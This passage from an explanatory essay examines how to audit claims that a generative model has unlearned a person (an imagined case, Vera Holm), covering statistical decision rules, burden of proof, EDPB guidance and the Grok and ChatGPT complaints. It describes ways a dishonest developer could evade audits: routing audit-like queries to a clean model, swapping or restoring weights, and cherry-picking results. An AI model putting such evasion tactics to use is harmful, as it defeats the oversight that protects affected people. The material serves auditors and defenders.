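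More data may not be enough to expose a broken guarantee. Ribero and colleagues tested their method on procedures from differential privacy, a related field whose guarantee has the same form with $\delta = 0$. One of these procedures, SVT3, is known to violate the guarantee for every finite $\varepsilon$. With 5,000 samples from each side, their test detected the violation in only 17.5% of trials, and an older test never detected it.

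Establishing an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ guarantee requires a proof about the company's procedure and a check that the software follows the proof. Audits can help with the check by catching programming errors.

An auditor should also check for differences in both directions. Before unlearning, five membership attacks on a model from Turani and colleagues distinguished the examples to be forgotten from unseen ones almost perfectly. Afterwards, four of the five scored about 0.25, where 0.5 is guessing, because the method had made the forgotten examples look less familiar than material the model had never seen. These scores are no better than 0.5, since an attacker who reversed the rule would score 0.75, as Turani and colleagues point out.

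The computation required is another obstacle. Maini and colleagues note that the guidelines for a 2023 unlearning competition involved training and unlearning more than 500 copies of a model, which is impossible for a large language model. An auditor often gets only one model and can learn little about a distribution from it.

So far, we have assumed that the company is honest. A dishonest company that only lets the auditor send queries could recognise the audit questions and treat them differently. Turani and colleagues' gate, which they built for a legitimate purpose, responded to 86% of questions about the forgotten material and 1% of unrelated ones. A dishonest company could use a similar gate to send questions that look like an audit to a small model that never saw the data, and all others to the original model.

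Handing over the weights doesn't solve the problem if the company can choose which weights to hand over. Maini and colleagues cite work by Thudi and colleagues showing that, in some settings, even a complete training record isn't enough to verify unlearning.

The company could also cheat if it knows which photographs the auditor will check. It could leave those out of the original training, pass the audit, and ignore Holm's request. The auditor should therefore choose the records at random and keep the choice secret until training is over. The auditor should also run the unlearning procedure independently and use a cryptographic fingerprint to check that the audited weights are the ones the public uses. Even then, the company could keep a copy of the original model and put it back into service after the audit.

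## Deciding how much evidence is enough and writing the conclusion

Anyone acting on a removal claim could accept a false claim, which leaves a model in use that still produces the target, or reject a true one, which creates unnecessary work for the developer. How strong the evidence must be depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Odds and costs

Let $q$ be the probability, given all the evidence, that the removal worked. Let $C_a$ be the cost of accepting a false claim and $C_r$ the cost of rejecting a true one. The expected cost is $(1-q)\,C_a$ for accepting and $q\,C_r$ for rejecting, so accepting is cheaper when

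$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{C_a}{C_r}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal the likelihood ratio times the prior odds. The evidence is therefore strong enough when

$$LR > \frac{C_a}{C_r} \div \text{prior odds}.$$

Suppose that in Vera Holm's imagined case, accepting a false claim costs €200,000 and rejecting a true one costs €20,000. Accepting the claim is then justified only if the odds that it is true exceed 10 to 1, a probability of 91%. If only one claimed removal in ten is real, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio must exceed 90. The weak test described earlier, which passes 95% of real removals and 40% of failed ones, gives a ratio of 2.4. On the Forensic Science Regulator's verbal scale for ratios based on limited data, a ratio from 1 to 3 does not help to decide between the two propositions.

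A third option is to collect more evidence. After a pass on the weak test, the probability that the removal worked is 21%, so under the rule we reject the claim. The expected cost of doing so is 21% of €20,000, or about €4,200. Even a perfect further test would be worth no more than that to someone who bears the costs of both kinds of error.

In practice, Holm suffers from the pictures while the company pays for the editing, so both could apply the rule correctly to their own losses and reach opposite decisions. The examiner should therefore leave weighing these losses, like setting the prior odds, to whoever decides the case.

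Harm also tends to grow with the number of pictures, which the rule doesn't take into account. Suppose each picture of Holm does €50 of harm, a better edit costs €20,000, and users send 100,000 requests a year that describe her. The better edit pays for itself within a year if it prevents 400 pictures, which is a leak rate of 0.4%. The company can use a calculation like this to justify its equivalence margin independently of the test result.

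Hutson and colleagues similarly argue that regulators should match the legal remedy to the harm. Targeted unlearning would be enough in some cases, while others would require deleting the whole model.

### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Holm's estimated leak rate was 1.3%. The interval, after allowing for the uncertain false match rate and cutting off values below zero, was 0% to 6.6%. Suppose the agreed limit is 1 in 1,000. The interval includes rates both below and far above that limit, so the company loses if it must show that the rate is below the limit, and Holm loses if she must show that it is above.

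The Forensic Science Regulator puts the burden on whoever alleges a breach. An examiner can say a measurement exceeds a legal limit only if the whole uncertainty interval lies above the limit. This suits criminal trials, where the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, but it isn't obviously right for a company that has announced a successful removal.

The best argument for making developers prove removal is that they have the model. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, point out that users without special access can't tell whether a company has unlearned their data. They also argue that companies have a reason not to do it properly, because unlearning makes a model less accurate. In their mathematical model, the loss of accuracy is proportional to $\eta^2/\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the share of the data removed and $\varepsilon$ is the unlearning guarantee explained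 earlier, so halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the loss.

If Holm has the burden of proof, the company also gains by keeping its model closed and its tests small. Suppose a proper removal costs €20,000 and the fine for a false claim is €200,000. A company that cares only about money will skip the removal if it thinks its chance of being caught is below 10%.

The argument for making the complainant prove that the target remains is that one good picture is enough to prove it, whereas a small developer with thousands of requests could not afford to generate and check 3,000 images for each. Strict audits can also fail honest companies. Lin and colleagues model an auditor that runs several independent tests and declares a breach if the company fails any of them. If each test wrongly fails an honest company 5% of the time, an audit with 20 tests will wrongly fail it 64% of the time.

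A Dutch court heard a version of this argument in a case about xAI's chatbot, Grok. Offlimits, a foundation that fights online abuse, wanted the court to stop Grok from making sexual images of real people without their consent. According to IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non-consensual nudes*, xAI's lawyers argued that a "100% guarantee" was impossible because malicious users keep finding ways around the safeguards.

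The lawyers were probably right about that, but it is an argument only against requiring a rate of zero. Developers could still bear the burden of proof, because they can show that a rate is below a stated limit without showing that it is zero.

xAI had also undermined its own position by categorically denying that such content could still be made. As Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* reports, Offlimits made a sexualised video of a real person from one uploaded photograph on the day the denial was sent. The judges held that this raised reasonable doubt about the company's certainty. On 26 March 2026 they issued a preliminary injunction. The prohibition quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026) contains no permitted rate.

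The case concerned a type of image, not the removal of one person, and the user supplied the likeness. Still, the way the evidence developed suggests a workable compromise for removal claims. The complainant would first have to produce one confirmed output and the prompt that produced it. The developer would then have to show that the leak rate is below the agreed limit. This spares developers from answering baseless complaints, and complainants from estimating a leak rate for a model they can't inspect. If the weights are public, Holm's own expert can run the tests, which weakens the argument for putting the burden on the developer.

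### What European data protection law requires

The European Data Protection Board, made up mainly of the EU's national data protection authorities, explains in Opinion 28/2024 when a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous (EDPB, 2024). An anonymous model falls outside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. To qualify, the likelihood that someone could extract a person's data directly from the model must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that someone could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use to get the data.

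The part about queries resembles the ordinary-use and search claims, and the part about extraction resembles the recovery claim. The EDPB gives no number for "insignificant", so a company could argue that it means one in 1,000 and Holm could argue that it means one in a million.

The EDPB is clearer that the likelihood must be insignificant for every person whose data the developer used, so a low average is not enough. The two people whose removal failed under the middle policy in Tok's audit would have good grounds for complaint, even though the average was low. The EDPB also expects different levels of testing for a public model and one that only employees can use. It warns that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The developer has the burden of proof, so if an authority can't confirm that the measures were effective, it may find that the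 developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

This standard doesn't fully fit Holm's case because it applies to the whole model. Removing her would not make the model anonymous if it could still draw thousands of other real people.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) include a test that closely resembles the never-learned claim. It checks whether a fact inferred about a person from supposedly anonymous data depends on that person's records. The tester removes those records from a copy of the data and tries the inference again. If it works equally well, it comes from knowledge about people in general. The EDPB says that people can also make such inferences by prompting an AI model. In Holm's case, the tester would give the same description to a model trained without her photographs. If that model drew an equally good likeness, the likeness would not be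 evidence that the company's model retained her data.

The guidelines repeat that the likelihood of identification need not be zero, and again give no number. They let organisations choose which of two mistakes to risk. An organisation can assess what each recipient could do with the data, but it may overlook somebody's abilities and wrongly call the data anonymous. Or it can ignore the differences between recipients, which is simpler but may lead it to treat anonymous data as personal. The decision rule involves the same choice, but the guidelines don't include its measure of how bad each mistake would be.

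A second set of guidelines, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), is more pessimistic about unlearning. It states that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. For sensitive data collected by accident, such as health information, the EDPB expects developers to filter outputs now and consider unlearning in the longer term, so for now this standard resembles the ordinary-use and search claims. Both sets of guidelines were drafts, open for comment until 30 October 2026.

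A complaint against OpenAI shows why the choice of claim matters. ChatGPT falsely stated that Hjalmar Holmen, a real Norwegian man, had murdered two of his children. The privacy group noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model. Ireland's authority now leads the case, which noyb lists as pending.

According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway*, the false story stopped appearing after an update, which noyb attributes to ChatGPT now searching the web for information about people. The ordinary-use claim may therefore already be true. But noyb and Holmen worry that the model still contains the information, a concern closer to the recovery claim. In Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, noyb says OpenAI had previously told the group that the company could block data on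 certain prompts but not erase it.

The never-learned claim would be a poor standard in Holmen's case. ChatGPT may have invented the crime because it had too little information about him, and a model trained without data about him would have even less.

### How sound measurements become a misleading report

A company can measure everything correctly and still mislead, most easily by testing many edited versions and reporting the best. Suppose it makes 20 edits, all of which leave the model drawing Holm in 1% of images. It tests each on 300 independent images, and an edit passes if none of them shows her. Each edit has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is

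$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%.$$

If the company had tested a single edit, a pass would have been fairly good evidence that the removal worked. If the test passes 95% of successful removals and 5% of ineffective ones, the likelihood ratio is $95/5 = 19$. But a company with 20 ineffective edits can report at least one pass 64% of the time, so the ratio for "our best version passed" is at most $100/64$, or about 1.6. The company can avoid this problem by choosing the best version on one set of prompts and testing it once on a new set.

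Changing the threshold after seeing the results can have a similar effect. Suppose 13 of 1,000 pictures are half-erased likenesses of Holm and the rest are women who fit her description. The recogniser should flag about 203 pictures at the lower threshold used earlier and about 15 at the higher one, so the flag rate falls from 20% to 1.5% although the pictures are the same. Most of the lost flags were false matches, but the recogniser now also misses about eight of the 13 likenesses. Correcting for the error rates at each threshold would give 1.3% in both cases. The company misleads its readers if it reports only the lower flag rate.

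Dropping failed generations is harder to spot, because some exclusions are reasonable. A half-erased face can easily look like a failed picture. If a reviewer discards 100 of the 1,000 pictures for poor quality, including ten of the 13 likenesses, the leak rate appears to be 3 in 900, or 0.3%, instead of 1.3%. The Forensic Science Regulator similarly warns that examining only part of the collected material may produce a biased sample and a misleading opinion. The company should write its exclusion rules before the test and publish the number of pictures it excluded.

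Multiplying likelihood ratios can make weak evidence look overwhelming. Suppose ten pictures from one prompt each have a ratio of 2.7 in favour of Holm. Their product is about 21,000, but multiplying is correct only if the pictures are independent under both propositions. For two pictures $E_1$ and $E_2$, the correct ratio is

$$LR(E_1, E_2) = LR(E_1) \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, S)},$$

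where $H$ means that they show Holm and $S$ that they show somebody else. If the prompt makes the model draw nearly the same face every time, the second picture is almost certain under either proposition once we have seen the first. The last fraction is then close to 1, and ten pictures are worth little more than one. The Regulator calls this mistake "double-counting".

Companies can make the same mistake in their own favour. The 300 clean images in the first test of Holm seemed to favour a leak rate of zero over one of 1% by a factor of 20. If they are worth only 55 independent images, as estimated earlier, the factor is about 1.7.

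### A report on the imagined case

The Regulator expects an expert's report to include the propositions, the results, the background information, the sources of any data, and the statistical methods and their validation. A short report on Holm could meet most of these requirements. The details below are invented.

> We did not establish that fewer than 1 in 1,000 images show Vera Holm when users describe her without naming her. We fixed the limit, prompts and threshold in advance, then generated one image from each of 1,000 descriptions. A face recogniser that we had not used in the edit marked 205 of them. It detects 99.9% of good likenesses and 87% of half-erased ones. Its false match rate is 19.46%, estimated from 500 images that a reference model trained without Holm made from the same kind of prompts. The corrected leak rate is 1.3% (95% interval 0% to 6.6%). The difference from the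 reference model could be due to chance, but the results are also compatible with 66 pictures of Holm per 1,000. An expert with 10,000 queries and no photograph of Holm found no prompt that drew her more than one time in ten. The same search found nine of ten presenters whom the model still draws. We tested one edited version and excluded no images. We did not test misspellings, other languages, uploaded photographs or recovery from the weights, and nobody has yet inspected the 205 marked images.

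The company might instead write in its press release, "The identity was removed." This presents a categorical opinion as fact and gives no rate or limit that a test could contradict. The report gives a limit and states that the results do not show the model meets it.

"The identity" could mean Holm's name, her face or her photographs in the training data. The report concerns only her face, as judged by a particular recogniser. It also gives the recogniser's false match rate, so readers can see why 205 flagged images don't mean 205 pictures of her.

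"Removed" suggests that nothing of Holm is left in the model. The report covers only the model's responses to certain prompts, and states that nobody tried to recover Holm from the weights. The comparison with the reference model doesn't show that Holm is gone either, because the test may have been too small to detect a real difference.

The press release doesn't mention whether anyone searched for prompts that bring Holm back. The report gives the size of the search and its success with other presenters, so the failure to find Holm is moderately good evidence that she was removed. The report also states that the company tested one version and excluded nothing, which rules out two of the ways to mislead described above, if readers trust the company.

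The EDPB tells organisations in its guidelines on anonymisation not to call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people are still identifiable. A similar rule for "removed" would have delayed this press release at least until somebody had looked at the 205 marked images. If 13 of them really showed Holm, as in the earlier example, the company would know its claim was false.
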